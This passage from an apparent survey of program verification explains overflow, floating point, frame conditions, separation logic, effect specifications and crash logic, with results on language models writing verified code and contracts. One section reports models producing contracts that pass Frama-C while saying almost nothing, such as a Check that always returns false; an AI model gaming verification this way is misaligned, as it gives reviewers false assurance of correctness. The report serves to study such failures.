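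Bloch's faster repair for Java, `(low + high) >>> 1`, depends on wraparound. The sum may be negative, but the same 32 bits read as an unsigned number give the true sum, because the true sum is always below 2³². The operator `>>>` shifts those bits one place to the right without treating the first as a sign, which halves the unsigned number.

Proofs about bits can be hard for automatic solvers. The solver Z3 couldn't apply the divisor invariant to the function's result when 64-bit remainders were involved, so Delmas and colleagues settled for the easier postcondition.

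Assembly programs do arithmetic only in fixed-width registers. Rao and Lee (2026) built the benchmark *s2n-bignum-bench* from a library of cryptographic assembly routines that Amazon Web Services uses and had already verified in the proof assistant HOL Light. A model receives a routine's formal specification and has to write the proof.

Python, Lean and Dafny have **arbitrary-precision integers**, which use as much memory as their value requires. A proof over the mathematical integers therefore applies directly to the program, for both Check and the midpoint. The Factor post favored this approach and pointed to the "number tower", an old arrangement of numeric types in which a result too big for one type is stored in a larger one.

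Arbitrary-precision integers are slower because the program must check on each operation whether the result still fits in a machine word and, if it doesn't, allocate memory and work through several words. This hardly matters for one midpoint per pass, but it would matter a great deal in the inner loop of a cipher. The code that implements these integers also uses fixed-width arithmetic, and the overflow in the Lean runtime's allocation size was in code at that level.

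### Floating point

Specifications for physical or statistical programs often use real numbers, but the programs use floating point. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The common 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Most real numbers, including 0.1, have no exact representation, so the computer rounds them.

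Under the IEEE 754 standard, as Boldo and Marché explain, each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root returns the correctly rounded exact result. There is no such guarantee for a long series of operations. For example:

(1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1

Neighboring 64-bit floats near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so rounding loses the 1 in the first calculation. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, and a program that adds the same numbers in a different order may get a different total.

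Rounding can also invalidate a proof of termination. Suppose x starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 to x while x is below 20,000,000. Over the reals, the measure 20,000,000 − x falls by one on each pass, so the loop terminates. But a 32-bit float has only 24 significant binary digits. Once x reaches 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which rounds back down to 16,777,216, so the loop never ends.

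Floating-point numbers also include NaN ("not a number"), which results from dividing zero by zero. NaN is not less than, greater than or equal to anything, including itself. Suppose a program rejects x if x < 0 or x > 100. Over the reals, it accepts only values from 0 to 100, but it also accepts NaN because both comparisons are false.

Verifiers differ in how much of floating-point arithmetic they model. The simplest model treats floats as real numbers with unlimited range and precision. A stricter one includes rounding and requires a proof that no result exceeds the largest float. The most complete model also includes infinities, NaN and the separate values +0 and −0. In Frama-C, a verification tool for C, tests that classify a float always give the same result under the simplest model. If a test for NaN is always false, the branch that handles NaN is unreachable, and the verifier can prove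 any claim about it, just as it can for code after an endless loop.

A proof that treats floats as reals shows that the formula is right, with no wrong sign, missing case or misplaced index, and one can bound the rounding error separately. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes treating floats as reals as a long-recognized error, and it is an error if one stops without accounting for rounding.

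With 64-bit floats, rounding changes a result by a factor of at most 1 ± 2⁻⁵³, as long as the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format. Adding 1,000 non-negative numbers takes 999 additions, so the relative error is at most about 999 × 2⁻⁵³, or roughly 10⁻¹³. The postcondition changes accordingly:

result = total   becomes   |result − total| ≤ ε × total

Here ε is the bound just calculated. The bound can be useless for numbers of mixed sign, because subtraction may cancel almost everything except the error, as it does with 10¹⁶. The program also takes the wrong branch if the true value is just below a threshold and the computed value is just above it, and its answer can then be far from the correct one.

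The bound also assumes that the compiler does not change the arithmetic. Diffblue's *CProver manual* advises against options such as GCC's `-ffast-math`, which allow transformations that violate IEEE 754 and can make the program's results differ from the verifier's.

### How benchmarks model numbers

When a language model writes verified code, the verification language largely determines the arithmetic. One task from Bursuc and colleagues is to add two binary numbers given as lists of bits. The list elements are unbounded integers in Dafny and Lean but signed 8-bit integers in Verus. A Lean program can convert both lists to integers, add them and convert the sum back, whatever their length. In Verus, the number a long list represents won't fit in any machine integer, so the program has to add bit by bit and carry.

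In the group of big-number tasks that includes this one, at least one model solved 48.4% of the tasks in Dafny, 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues name overflow handling as one probable reason why models did worse in Verus than in Dafny. The figures are hard to compare, though, because some of the Verus specifications deviated from the Dafny originals. Across the whole benchmark, the models did worse in Lean than in Verus (27% against 44%) even though Lean has unbounded integers, so other differences between the languages must matter more.

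In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the translation problem by having experts write matching contracts for 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Zhao and colleagues attribute Dafny's lead partly to its unbounded integers and automatic memory management. But their error counts suggest that much of the gap arose because the model was still making syntax and type errors in Verus after 15 rounds of repair.

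Programs with the same contract can also have different guarantees. If somebody ports a verified Dafny program to Rust and replaces its unbounded integers with 32-bit ones for speed, the proof doesn't rule out overflow in the port. A binary search with the old midpoint formula is correct with unbounded integers, but the port would have the 2006 bug.

Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, had models write both C programs and their contracts, then used Frama-C to prove that the programs met the contracts. On three benchmarks, between 44.5% and 80.0% of tasks ended with a proved program whose contract captured at least part of the request. Frama-C can model integers as natural or machine integers, and can generate separate checks for overflow. Wang and Sun report a setting that treats floats as reals, but not whether the overflow checks were on. Missing overflow checks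 are easy to overlook in the output. In an example in the *WP manual*, Frama-C prints the warning "Missing RTE guards" (RTE stands for run-time error) and then reports that it proved 2 of 2 goals.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) uses a separate pass to check arithmetic. Its prompt has a language model work out the range of values each C or C++ function can return, then use those ranges when analyzing the function's callers. The prompt covers integer overflow, division by zero and invalid bit shifts, but excludes memory errors, which other passes handle. This pass can find bugs like the one in the midpoint line, but a language model's range analysis does not prove that none remain.

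Floating point gets less attention. Wang and Sun excluded tasks with numerical tolerances from one of their benchmarks and caution against applying their results to floating-point code. Bursuc and colleagues' collection includes a task on convolution, which combines two lists of floats into a third whose entries are sums of products. The task's postcondition constrains only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would pass.

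## What must the program leave unchanged?

A postcondition describes the few changes a program must make. The caller also needs everything else to stay the same, but people rarely write that down because the list would be so long. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered this difficulty in artificial intelligence in 1969, and it became known as the frame problem. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the example of a robot that drops something. Besides an axiom for what dropping does, one needs an axiom stating that dropping doesn't change any object's color, and similar axioms for nearly every other pair of action and property.

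*On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the same problem in software. A procedure should change only what it has to, but a precondition and postcondition alone provide no short way to require that.

### The overwritten secret

Check has to read two arrays. If it may also write to them, this version is possible:

```
i := 0
while i < 16:
    secret[i] := guess[i]
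    i := i + 1
return true
```

This version of Check copies the guess over the secret and returns true. The contract requires the result to be true exactly when secret[k] = guess[k] for every k. Nezamabadi and colleagues explain that a Dafny postcondition refers to the state after the body has run. The arrays are equal by then, even if they differed at the start, so this version meets the contract. Its proof uses the same loop invariant as the ordinary version's, that the arrays match at every position below i.

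A login service that used this function would admit anyone who submitted sixteen bytes. It would then lock out the real user, because the intruder's token would have replaced the stored one.

One repair is to refer to the old values in the postcondition. Verifiers usually have an expression old(e) for the value e had when the function started, so the postcondition can require the result to be true exactly when old(secret[k]) = old(guess[k]) for every k. The copying version now fails. But a version still passes if it compares the arrays, saves the answer, copies the guess over the secret and then returns the saved answer. A wrong guess gets false the first time and true the second time, so an attacker only has to submit it twice.

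The other repair is to forbid the write with a clause such as "modifies nothing", which rules out both bad versions. The clause also makes old(secret[k]) equal to secret[k], so the original postcondition has its intended meaning and Check needs no other repair.

Both repairs become necessary when a function has a good reason to write. Suppose the service wants Check to erase the guess from memory after comparing it, a common precaution with passwords:

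```
requires  secret and guess are different arrays
modifies  guess
ensures   result = true if and only if
          secret[k] = old(guess[k]) for every k from 0 to 15
ensures   guess[k] = 0 for every k from 0 to 15
```

Without `old`, the function would have to return true exactly when the secret was all zeros. Without the limit on writes, it could erase the secret too. The new precondition forbids passing the same array as both arguments, because erasing the guess would then erase the secret. Two names for the same memory are called aliases, and they cause much of the trouble with frames.

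### Modifies clauses

Frames matter most at function calls. When a verifier checks a function that calls another, it normally uses only the other function's contract. *Software Specification*, a set of university lecture notes, gives an example with a class Cell that holds one number. Its method setX(v) has the postcondition that the cell's number equals v. A program sets cell c1 to 5, sets cell c2 to 10, and then asserts that c1 still holds 5. The assertion is true, but the verifier can't prove it, because the contract would allow c2.setX(10) to change c1.

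The standard remedy is a clause that lists the memory a function may change. *AutoFrame (2018)* gives its name as `modifies` in Dafny, `assignable` in JML (a specification language for Java) and `only` in a proposed Eiffel syntax. In ACSL, the contract language that Frama-C uses for C, it is `assigns`. When checking the function itself, the verifier requires a proof that every write lands inside the listed set. When checking a caller, it discards everything it had established about that set, keeps everything it had established about other memory, and adds the postcondition. Delmas and colleagues call the discarding step "havocking", which Kani does by giving each listed location an arbitrary value of its type.

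Dafny and Frama-C treat a missing clause in opposite ways. A Dafny method without `modifies` may not change any object that existed before the call, so Dafny would reject the copying version of Check by default. A C function without `assigns` may change anything, so Frama-C would accept the copying version unless somebody added an `assigns` clause.

### Dynamic frames

A fixed list of variables works for two arrays, but not for a token store that adds linked nodes as users sign up. The caller can't list nodes that don't exist yet, and the store's author doesn't want callers to depend on its internals.

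In *Dynamic Frames*, Kassios (2006) proposed letting a specification name a set of memory locations whose membership can change as the program runs. For example, the store's footprint might be defined as all the locations it currently uses. The store's method for adding a token then has the clause "modifies store.footprint", which exposes no internal detail. If two stores have disjoint footprints, adding a token to one leaves the other unchanged. To keep them disjoint, the contract also requires that a footprint grow only by adding newly allocated memory.

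Other approaches at the time kept such reasoning sound by restricting programs, for example by controlling which parts of a program could hold an alias. Kassios needed no such restriction because a contract can state which regions must not overlap.

*An Automatic Verifier for Java-Like Programs Based on Dynamic Frames* gives each method a footprint that bounds what it may read as well as what it may write. Suppose store.contains(token) only reads. If a caller knows that the method returns true and then writes only to memory outside the method's footprint, the method must still return true. Without the bound on reads, the caller would have to assume that any write might change the result.

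The price is that somebody has to state which footprints are disjoint. Ten structures have 45 pairs.

### Separation logic

In separation logic, the assertion x ↦ 3 means that the memory cell at address x holds 3 and that the code being verified owns that cell. The assertion P \* Q is a form of "and". It means that the heap (the memory a program allocates as it runs) splits into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q. So x ↦ 3 \* y ↦ 3 implies that x and y are different addresses.

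The logic's frame rule is:

if {P} C {Q}, then {P \* R} C {Q \* R}

Here R is any assertion about the rest of the heap that doesn't mention a program variable C assigns to. For example, a heap might have two cells, at x and y, that both hold 3, and a command might write 5 into the cell at x.

1. The command needs only one cell, so its own triple is {x ↦ 3} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5}.
2. Let R be y ↦ 3.
3. The frame rule gives {x ↦ 3 \* y ↦ 3} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5 \* y ↦ 3}.

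If \* were an ordinary "and", the last step would be wrong, because the two names could refer to the same cell, and y would then hold 5.

The rule is sound because a command may touch only cells that its precondition grants it or that it allocates itself. If the command in step 1 also wrote to y, the first triple would have no proof. The precondition therefore doubles as the frame, and no separate `modifies` clause is necessary. (A concurrent form of the logic divides the heap among threads in a similar way.)

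Let S and G stand for the contents of the two arrays. Check's contract becomes:

{secret ↦ S \* guess ↦ G} Check {secret ↦ S \* guess ↦ G, and result = true if and only if S = G}

Since S appears in both the precondition and the postcondition, the secret can't change, and the result depends on its original contents. But if the postcondition only required secret to hold some sixteen bytes, Check could overwrite it, because the frame rule protects only memory that the precondition doesn't describe.

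*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) includes a C function that appends a number to a linked list. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that uses separation logic. The function's precondition is that the input is a list without cycles, and its postcondition is that the result is one too. The frame rule guarantees that the function leaves every other structure in memory unchanged, but the contract would still allow it to set every number in the list to zero, because the definition of a list accepts any values. Even this modest guarantee takes 34 lines of auxiliary specification for 16 lines of C.

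### Ownership in Rust

Rust programmers get many frames without writing any. Each value has one owner, and other code can borrow it through a reference. A shared reference, written `&T`, ordinarily permits only reading. An exclusive reference, `&mut T`, permits writing, and while it is in use nothing else may access the same data. Check's signature could be:

```
fn check(secret: &[u8; 16], guess: &[u8; 16]) -> bool
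```

The compiler rejects the copying version at the line that assigns to the secret. If the function has to erase the guess, the second parameter becomes `&mut [u8; 16]`. The compiler then also ensures that the two arrays don't overlap, so the contract no longer needs that precondition.

These frames are coarse. A function that takes an `&mut Account` to record the last login time can also replace the account's token, unless the token field is private to another module. Library types such as `Cell` and `Mutex` permit writes through shared references, and a function can update a global atomic counter that doesn't appear in its signature.

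Unsafe code weakens the guarantee further. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, a Rust programmer can dereference raw pointers or access mutable global variables. Delmas and colleagues explain that the developer is then responsible for the safety conditions these operations require. An unsafe block could turn the reference to the secret into a raw pointer and write through it. This is undefined behavior in Rust, but the compiler may well accept it. Kani's contracts include a `modifies` clause that developers can use for such functions.

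### Pure functions

In a pure functional language like Lean, an array is a value, like a number. A function can build a new array with one element replaced, but the caller's array keeps its contents, so nobody can write the overwriting version of Check.

This holds only inside the language, because compiled Lean programs do write to memory. For example, the runtime updates an array in place when nothing else refers to it. The bug that fuzzing exposed in the Lean runtime overwrote neighboring memory in programs whose source contained no such write.

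The frame problem can also reappear in pure functions. A login function might take the service's whole state and return a result and a new state. If its postcondition covers only the result, the new state may contain a different token. The postcondition must also require that the token, and every other part of the state that should not change, be the same in the new state as in the old.

### Frames that are too wide or too narrow

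Nezamabadi and colleagues use a method called Swap, which exchanges elements i and j of an array a. Its contract has the clause `modifies a` and a postcondition about those two elements. A Swap that also set every other element to zero would satisfy this contract. The ordinary implementation leaves the other elements unchanged, but a caller can rely only on the contract. If a sorting routine calls Swap, the verifier can't assume that the other elements kept their values, so it can't prove that the array still holds the same numbers. Swap needs a further postcondition, that a[k] = old(a[k]) for every k other than i and j.

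The widest frame, "may modify anything", is the default in ACSL. Every function satisfies it, and after a call the caller knows nothing about memory except what follows from the postcondition.

A frame that is too narrow blocks useful optimizations. Suppose the login service stores a hash of each token, and hashing a guess is slow. Check could store the last guess and its hash in private memory to avoid hashing the same guess again. "Modifies nothing" forbids this, even though Check would return the same results to the caller.

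The contract can leave out the private cache, whose invariant is that the remembered hash belongs to the remembered guess. According to *Dynamic Boundaries* (Naumann and Banerjee, 2010), hiding an internal invariant from the interface is sound if the invariant depends only on encapsulated state, meaning memory that outside code can't change. The hash and the guess are both private, so the cache's invariant meets this condition.

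Caching the answer instead would be a mistake. The invariant would be that the cached answer is true exactly when the cached guess matches the secret, and the service can break it by changing the secret. If the service revoked a stolen token and stored a new one, Check would keep accepting the old token until a different guess replaced it in the cache.

A more open solution is to use a dynamic frame, which puts the cache in a named footprint and lets Check modify only that footprint. Callers then know that Check leaves their own arrays unchanged. But every function that calls Check, directly or indirectly, must include the footprint in its own frame, so a small optimization can force edits throughout a program.

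All these frames concern memory only. A function that modifies nothing can still print the secret or send it over a network.

### Do language models supply correct frames?

Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, tested frames for 84 C functions from nine real programs, including an embedded operating system and a parser for security certificates. They counted a frame as error-free if Frama-C gave no warning that the `assigns` clause was missing or incomplete, Frama-C proved that the function writes only where the clause allows, and a separate analysis confirmed which inputs the written values depend on. ACSL records those inputs in the clause's optional `\from` part.

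Preguss, the strongest earlier tool they compared, uses a language model and verifier feedback to write ACSL contracts. AutoFraming, their own tool, can repair its output:

| Method | Functions with error-free frames | Proof goals proved |
|---|---|---|
| Preguss | 28 of 84 | 94.0% |
| Preguss, then repair by a model alone | 52 of 84 | 93.2% |
| Preguss, then AutoFraming | 80 of 84 | 96.8% |

Two thirds of the frames are faulty, yet 94% of the proof goals succeed, because a missing clause gives the verifier nothing to prove. In 51 of the 56 failures, Frama-C warned about a missing or incomplete clause. After AutoFraming strengthened the contracts, the number of goals rose from 1,378 to 1,687.

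AutoFraming generates the frame with conventional program analysis. The analysis finds every write that a caller could see, traces which inputs affect it, and works out which pointers must not overlap. The model receives the resulting clauses and writes the rest of the contract. The tool rejects any repair that deletes or weakens one of these clauses. The whole pipeline produced error-free frames for 78 functions. When Zhou and colleagues used only the model and the verifier's feedback, the number fell to 53.

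That gap may exaggerate how badly models do at naming what a function changes. Some of the errors concerned only the set of inputs in `\from`. A clause that omits this set counts as a failure even if it correctly lists the written memory, although a caller could still tell what stays the same. In other cases the model got the written memory wrong, for instance by giving "assigns nothing" for a function that writes two outputs, a mistake the verifier catches. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

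Aliases are harder to catch. One example reads two numbers from an array `buf` and stores their sum at an address `eaten`:

```
*eaten = buf[0];
*eaten = *eaten + buf[1];
```

If `buf` holds 3 and 5, the sum should be 8. But if the caller passes the address of `buf[1]` as `eaten`, the first line replaces the 5 with 3 and the result is 6. Preguss wrote a contract with the clause `assigns *eaten`, and Frama-C proved all of it. The clause is true even in the bad call, since the function writes only to `*eaten`, which happens to be `buf[1]` as well. What the contract lacks is a precondition that the two regions be separate. It must also lack the requirement that the result equal the sum of the original numbers, because no sound verifier could prove that for overlapping pointers. A stronger postcondition would have exposed the missing precondition. (In safe Rust, the compiler would reject the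 call.)

High proof rates elsewhere therefore provide little evidence about frames. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) tested a system on 604 C programs. Frama-C fully proved 96% of the specifications that the system produced with Gemini 3, but the paper did not measure the frames separately.

Models do worse with separation logic. Fan and colleagues asked models to supply the missing specifications for 303 C functions, and VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of this kind of verifier, including its syntax and treatment of the heap, rather than from faulty general logic. *Re:Form (2025)* examined 115 Dafny failures of a model with 3 billion parameters. Weak specifications accounted for 60 of them, and frame and `reads` violations were among the minor causes.

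A frame derived from the code can accurately list what a function modifies even when the function shouldn't modify it, and no accuracy score captures this limitation. Given the copying version of Check, a perfect analysis would report that the function assigns to all sixteen bytes of the secret, and the verifier would accept the clause even though the function is wrong. These clauses are worth reading because a reviewer might notice that a comparison function has permission to overwrite the secret, but somebody who knows what the function is for has to decide that it shouldn't.

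A model that writes both the code and the contract can fail in the opposite way, by supplying a frame and little else. Wang, Sun and colleagues looked for contracts that passed Frama-C but contained only clauses about things such as memory safety, frames and the range of the result, with no postcondition specific to the task. An example would be a version of Check that always returns false, with the contract "assigns nothing, and the result is true or false". On one benchmark, 9.5% of the passing programs from GPT-5.4 and 37.9% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had such contracts.

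## What may the program do outside its own memory?

This version of Check has one more line than the ordinary one:

```
append guess to the file "check.log"
i := 0
while i < 16:
    if secret[i] ≠ guess[i]: return false
    i := i + 1
return true
```

The program returns the right answer for every pair of arrays and changes neither array, so it meets the contract, even if the contract includes the clause "modifies nothing". But every successful login adds a valid token to a text file, and anyone who can read the file can use the token.

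A log file belongs to the operating system, so a frame condition on the program's memory doesn't cover it. When a program calls the operating system, the verifier relies on an unproved contract for that call. If the contract covers only memory, the verifier can't distinguish appending to a file from doing nothing.

### Effect types

In some languages the function's type would have exposed the extra line. A Lean function that takes two arrays and returns `Bool` can't write to a file, whereas one that returns `IO Bool` can. The logging version must return `IO Bool`, so it won't compile where a caller expects a plain `Bool`. The type can still miss some effects, because Lean has a debugging function that prints from pure code, and a programmer can bind a Lean function to C code that does anything. In Rust, C and Java, both versions of Check have the same type.

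An effect is anything a function does besides computing its result, and an effect type specifies which kinds of effect are possible. The effect type `IO` is very coarse. If Check must read the stored token from disk, its type becomes `IO Bool`, which also allows it to write the log, open a network connection or delete the token.

Finer types list the individual operations a function may request. *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (Chu, Guo and Hoffmann, 2026) describes algebraic effects as a generalization of exceptions. The programmer declares a set of operations, a function requests them, and a handler elsewhere in the program carries them out. If Check's type lists only the operation `readToken`, Check can't request a write.

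But a list of operations doesn't limit how often the function uses them, or in what order. A web server that may write to a socket could send no reply to a request, one reply, or ten thousand.

### Trace specifications

A contract has to refer to the trace to restrict the order and number of operations. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) gives such contracts for programs that use files and network sockets. The trace is a list, and each operation appends an event to it with the operation's arguments and result. A precondition can require that a file be open, meaning that the list contains an event that opened it and no later event that closed it. A postcondition can require that a function has closed every file it opened. The original Check should do nothing outside its own memory, so its contract need only require that the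 list be the same at the end as at the start.

A list of events describes one run of a program. An interaction tree describes all of them, with a branch for every answer the outside world might give. Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, built a library of such trees for Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. A tree has the type `itree E R`, where E is the set of events the program may produce and R is the type of its result. It consists of three kinds of node:

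```
Ret r      stop and return r
Tau t      take one silent internal step, then continue as t
Vis e k    produce event e, receive an answer x, then continue as k(x)
```

Trees can be infinitely deep, so a program that never stops has a tree too, without any need for fuel.

Suppose the token is in a file, and E has two events, Read(path) and Write(path, data). Here are an honest Check and a logging one:

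```
honest(guess)  = Vis (Read "token") (s ↦ Ret (s = guess))

logging(guess) = Vis (Read "token") (s ↦
                 Vis (Write "check.log" guess) (_ ↦ Ret (s = guess)))
```

The Read node has one branch for each possible content of the file, which makes 2¹²⁸ branches if the file always holds 16 bytes.

One way to specify "reads one file, writes nothing" is to shrink E. If its only event is ReadToken, the logging version has no type, and the type checker does the entire proof. If E has to keep both events because other parts of the program use them, the specification can be a condition on traces. For Xia and colleagues, a trace of a tree is a finite path from the root that records each event and the answer to it. The condition is:

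every event in every trace of the tree is Read "token"

The honest version passes. The logging version has a trace in which Write "check.log" follows the read, so it fails.

But the tree only describes the program's requests, which other code must carry out. Xia and colleagues translate a tree into the programming language OCaml and run it with a short handwritten loop that turns each event into a real system call. The proof doesn't cover that loop, so the tree would still satisfy its specification even if the loop's code for Read also appended the file's contents to a log.

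The original trees are also limited to first-order effects, so an event can carry a file name but not a piece of code that has its own effects. *Modular Denotational Semantics for Effects with Guarded Interaction Trees* (2023) removes this limit.

### Permissions and obligations

The tree `Ret false` also satisfies the condition on traces, though it never reads the file. A tree that takes silent steps forever satisfies it too. Xia and colleagues define refinement between trees as trace inclusion, so this silent loop refines every tree.

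The condition is a permission, which limits what the program may do. The phrase "reads one file" also implies an obligation, because the program is supposed to read that file. Neither implies the other. Suppose that Check must record each failed login in an audit file and must never send data over the network. A version that only returns the answer stays within the limit but fails to record the login. A version that writes the record and then emails it meets the obligation but breaks the limit.

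| | Permission | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Check never sends data | Check writes the audit record |
| Condition | No trace contains a send event | Every run reaches the write event |
| Satisfied by doing nothing | Yes | No |
| A violation shows up | At the forbidden event | Only once the run is over, or never |

It is easy to weaken an obligation by accident. For example, "every run that returns has written the record" is a form of partial correctness, so a program that loops forever without writing anything satisfies it. The specification must also require that the program eventually writes the record, which is a liveness property.

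A specification can demand both by requiring the program's tree to equal `honest(guess)`, ignoring any finite number of silent steps. Xia and colleagues proved that two trees are equal in this sense exactly when each refines the other, so the endless loop now fails. But this specification leaves the program no freedom, so a version that reads the file twice to guard against a disk error also fails. *Choice Trees* (2022) adds nondeterministic choice, so a single tree can represent several acceptable behaviors.

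Some obligations also depend on the outside world. Xia and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps asking for input until it receives a 9, so whether it stops depends on the input. Similarly, a specification can require Check to request the write, but Check can't guarantee that the disk has room.

The difference matters in practice because software can enforce a permission at run time. Andrici and colleagues' main example is a verified web server that passes each request to an untrusted handler, which may open and read files only from one folder. A monitor checks each of the handler's operations before it runs and blocks the forbidden ones. A check after the handler returned would be too late if the handler had already sent the password file somewhere.

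A monitor works by blocking actions, so it cannot make a handler respond. The server's own postcondition requires a response to every request, and the server meets it by sending an error message itself if the handler reports failure. This works only because the framework is limited to programs that terminate, since a handler that ran forever would leave the client waiting.

Permission to write to the audit file also doesn't restrict what the record may contain. If the record includes the secret, Check leaks it even though it writes only where it is allowed to.

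### Crashes

The trees represent a write as a single event, but a real write can stop halfway. Suppose the login service replaces a stolen token by writing a new token to disk block 7 and a new expiry date to block 8. If the power fails between the two writes, the disk may hold the new token with the old date. Disks also reorder writes for speed, so the disk may instead hold the stolen token with the new date, which extends the thief's access.

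A Hoare triple describes the state in which a program finishes, so it doesn't cover a crash partway through. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) presented the first file system with a machine-checked proof whose specification includes crashes. As a later version of the paper, *Certifying a File System Using Crash Hoare Logic* (Chajed, Chen and colleagues, 2017), explains, each procedure has a precondition, a postcondition and a crash condition, which covers every state the disk could be in if the machine stopped before the procedure finished.

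The logic represents each disk block by the last value written to it and a set of older values that the disk might still hold. Writing v to block a has this specification:

```
before   latest value v₀, older values S
after    latest value v,  older values S and v₀
crash    either of the two states above
```

The specification also uses the \* of separation logic to guarantee that all other blocks stay the same. After a crash, each block holds any one of its possible values. A separate `sync` operation forces pending writes onto the disk, which empties the sets of older values. If the service writes blocks 7 and 8 and loses power before a sync, each block may hold its old or new value, even if both write calls returned normally. Of the four possible disk states, the two with one old block and one new block are wrong.

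FSCQ avoids the two wrong disks with a write-ahead log, a technique that many file systems use:

1. The program collects the new values for both blocks in memory.
2. To commit, it writes them to a reserved area of the disk, then writes a commit record, and only then copies the values to blocks 7 and 8.
3. After a crash, a recovery procedure looks for the commit record. If the record is there, the procedure copies the values again and clears the log. Otherwise it just clears the log.

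The program has to sync after writing the values and before writing the commit record. Otherwise the commit record could reach the disk first, and recovery might copy garbage into both blocks. Forgetting a sync is a classic file-system bug, and FSCQ's proof rules it out.

The machine may also crash during recovery. Chajed and colleagues therefore prove that recovery's crash condition implies its precondition, so that recovery can safely restart after any number of crashes. Nobody can prove that recovery will finish, because the power might fail during every attempt. The specifications therefore express total correctness for runs without crashes and partial correctness for runs with them.

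The final theorem guarantees that if the update finishes without a crash, both blocks have their new values. If there was a crash and recovery has finished, it guarantees only that either both are new or both are old. If the theorem gave only this weaker guarantee in both cases, a procedure that did nothing would satisfy it.

Several researchers spent about a year and a half on FSCQ, mostly writing specifications and proofs. It was fast enough to run a mail server, at 118 milliseconds per message. The file system of the teaching system xv6, which has a similar design, took 103 milliseconds, and Linux's ext4 took 64 when it had to commit every call to disk before returning.

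The proof assumes that the disk writes each block completely or not at all, which Chajed and colleagues believe is true of many disks. The specification also allows FSCQ to report that it has run out of space even when it hasn't.

In 2018, other researchers tested a later version of FSCQ on 300 very short workloads with simulated crashes. In one, a file lost data even after an explicit request to save it. The developers fixed the bug, which came from an optimization in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell program to C.

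### Bugs at the boundary

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs of this kind in three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, verified in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both verified in Coq. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. The developers confirmed the reported problems but disputed whether one of them was a bug.

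They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the thin layer that connects the verified code to the operating system and the network:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer: communication | 5 | Verdi assumed that one call to receive data returns a whole request |
| Shim layer: disk | 3 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk |
| Shim layer: resource limits | 3 | A server that had fallen far behind needed an update too large for one packet |
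| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to execute one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Thirteen of the 16 bugs were at the boundary or in a specification. The shim and the other components at fault typically had a few hundred lines of code. Nine of the eleven shim bugs could crash or hang a server. All eleven were in Verdi and Chapar, and neither system's proofs were meant to show that servers keep responding.

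The disputed bug was in IronFleet's specification, which didn't require the program to discard duplicate requests. IronFleet's code does discard them, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. Without the feature, a bank transfer might go through twice because the network had duplicated a packet. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their notion of correctness didn't include executing requests exactly once. Both sides have a point, but a user who assumed that it did would not have discovered the mistake from the proof's success.

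The researchers spent over eight months on the study and found no bugs in the protocols, which were the part the proofs covered and the hardest part to get right. In a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs after a deliberate search is good evidence for verification.

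### Work on the boundary since 2017

One remedy is to verify more of the boundary. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no shim bugs, and its proof covered whether messages fit in a network packet. Xia and colleagues report using an interaction tree as the specification of a web server written in C, so that the proof includes the server's network behavior. The same tree can generate tests for unverified servers, such as Apache.

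Testing takes less work. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that runs the shim without the verified code and checks whether the shim meets the proof's assumptions. Together with tests for the specifications and the verifiers, the toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding those bugs, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would work on a new system.

The monitor of Andrici and colleagues protects a different boundary, the one between a verified program and unverified code in the same process. A machine-checked proof shows that the combined program obeys its trace specification. The monitor wouldn't have caught Verdi's mistake about receiving data, because that was a false assumption about the operating system. The untrusted code also has to be written in a subset of F\*, so the method doesn't yet apply to ordinary libraries.

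Bugs were still appearing in the same places in 2026. Bhargavan describes two recent ones in libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library in Rust. One was in an unverified wrapper around verified code. The other, which he introduced, was in a substitute for a special processor instruction, and his tests missed it because the computers he used had the real instruction.

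## How long will it run, and how much memory will it use?

A termination proof shows that a program will finish, but not when. Nor does it limit how much memory the program uses on the way. This version of Check compares the first two bytes and then calls itself on copies of the rest:

```
if length(secret) = 0: return true
same := (secret[0] = guess[0])
rest := Check(copy of secret[1..], copy of guess[1..])
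return same and rest
```

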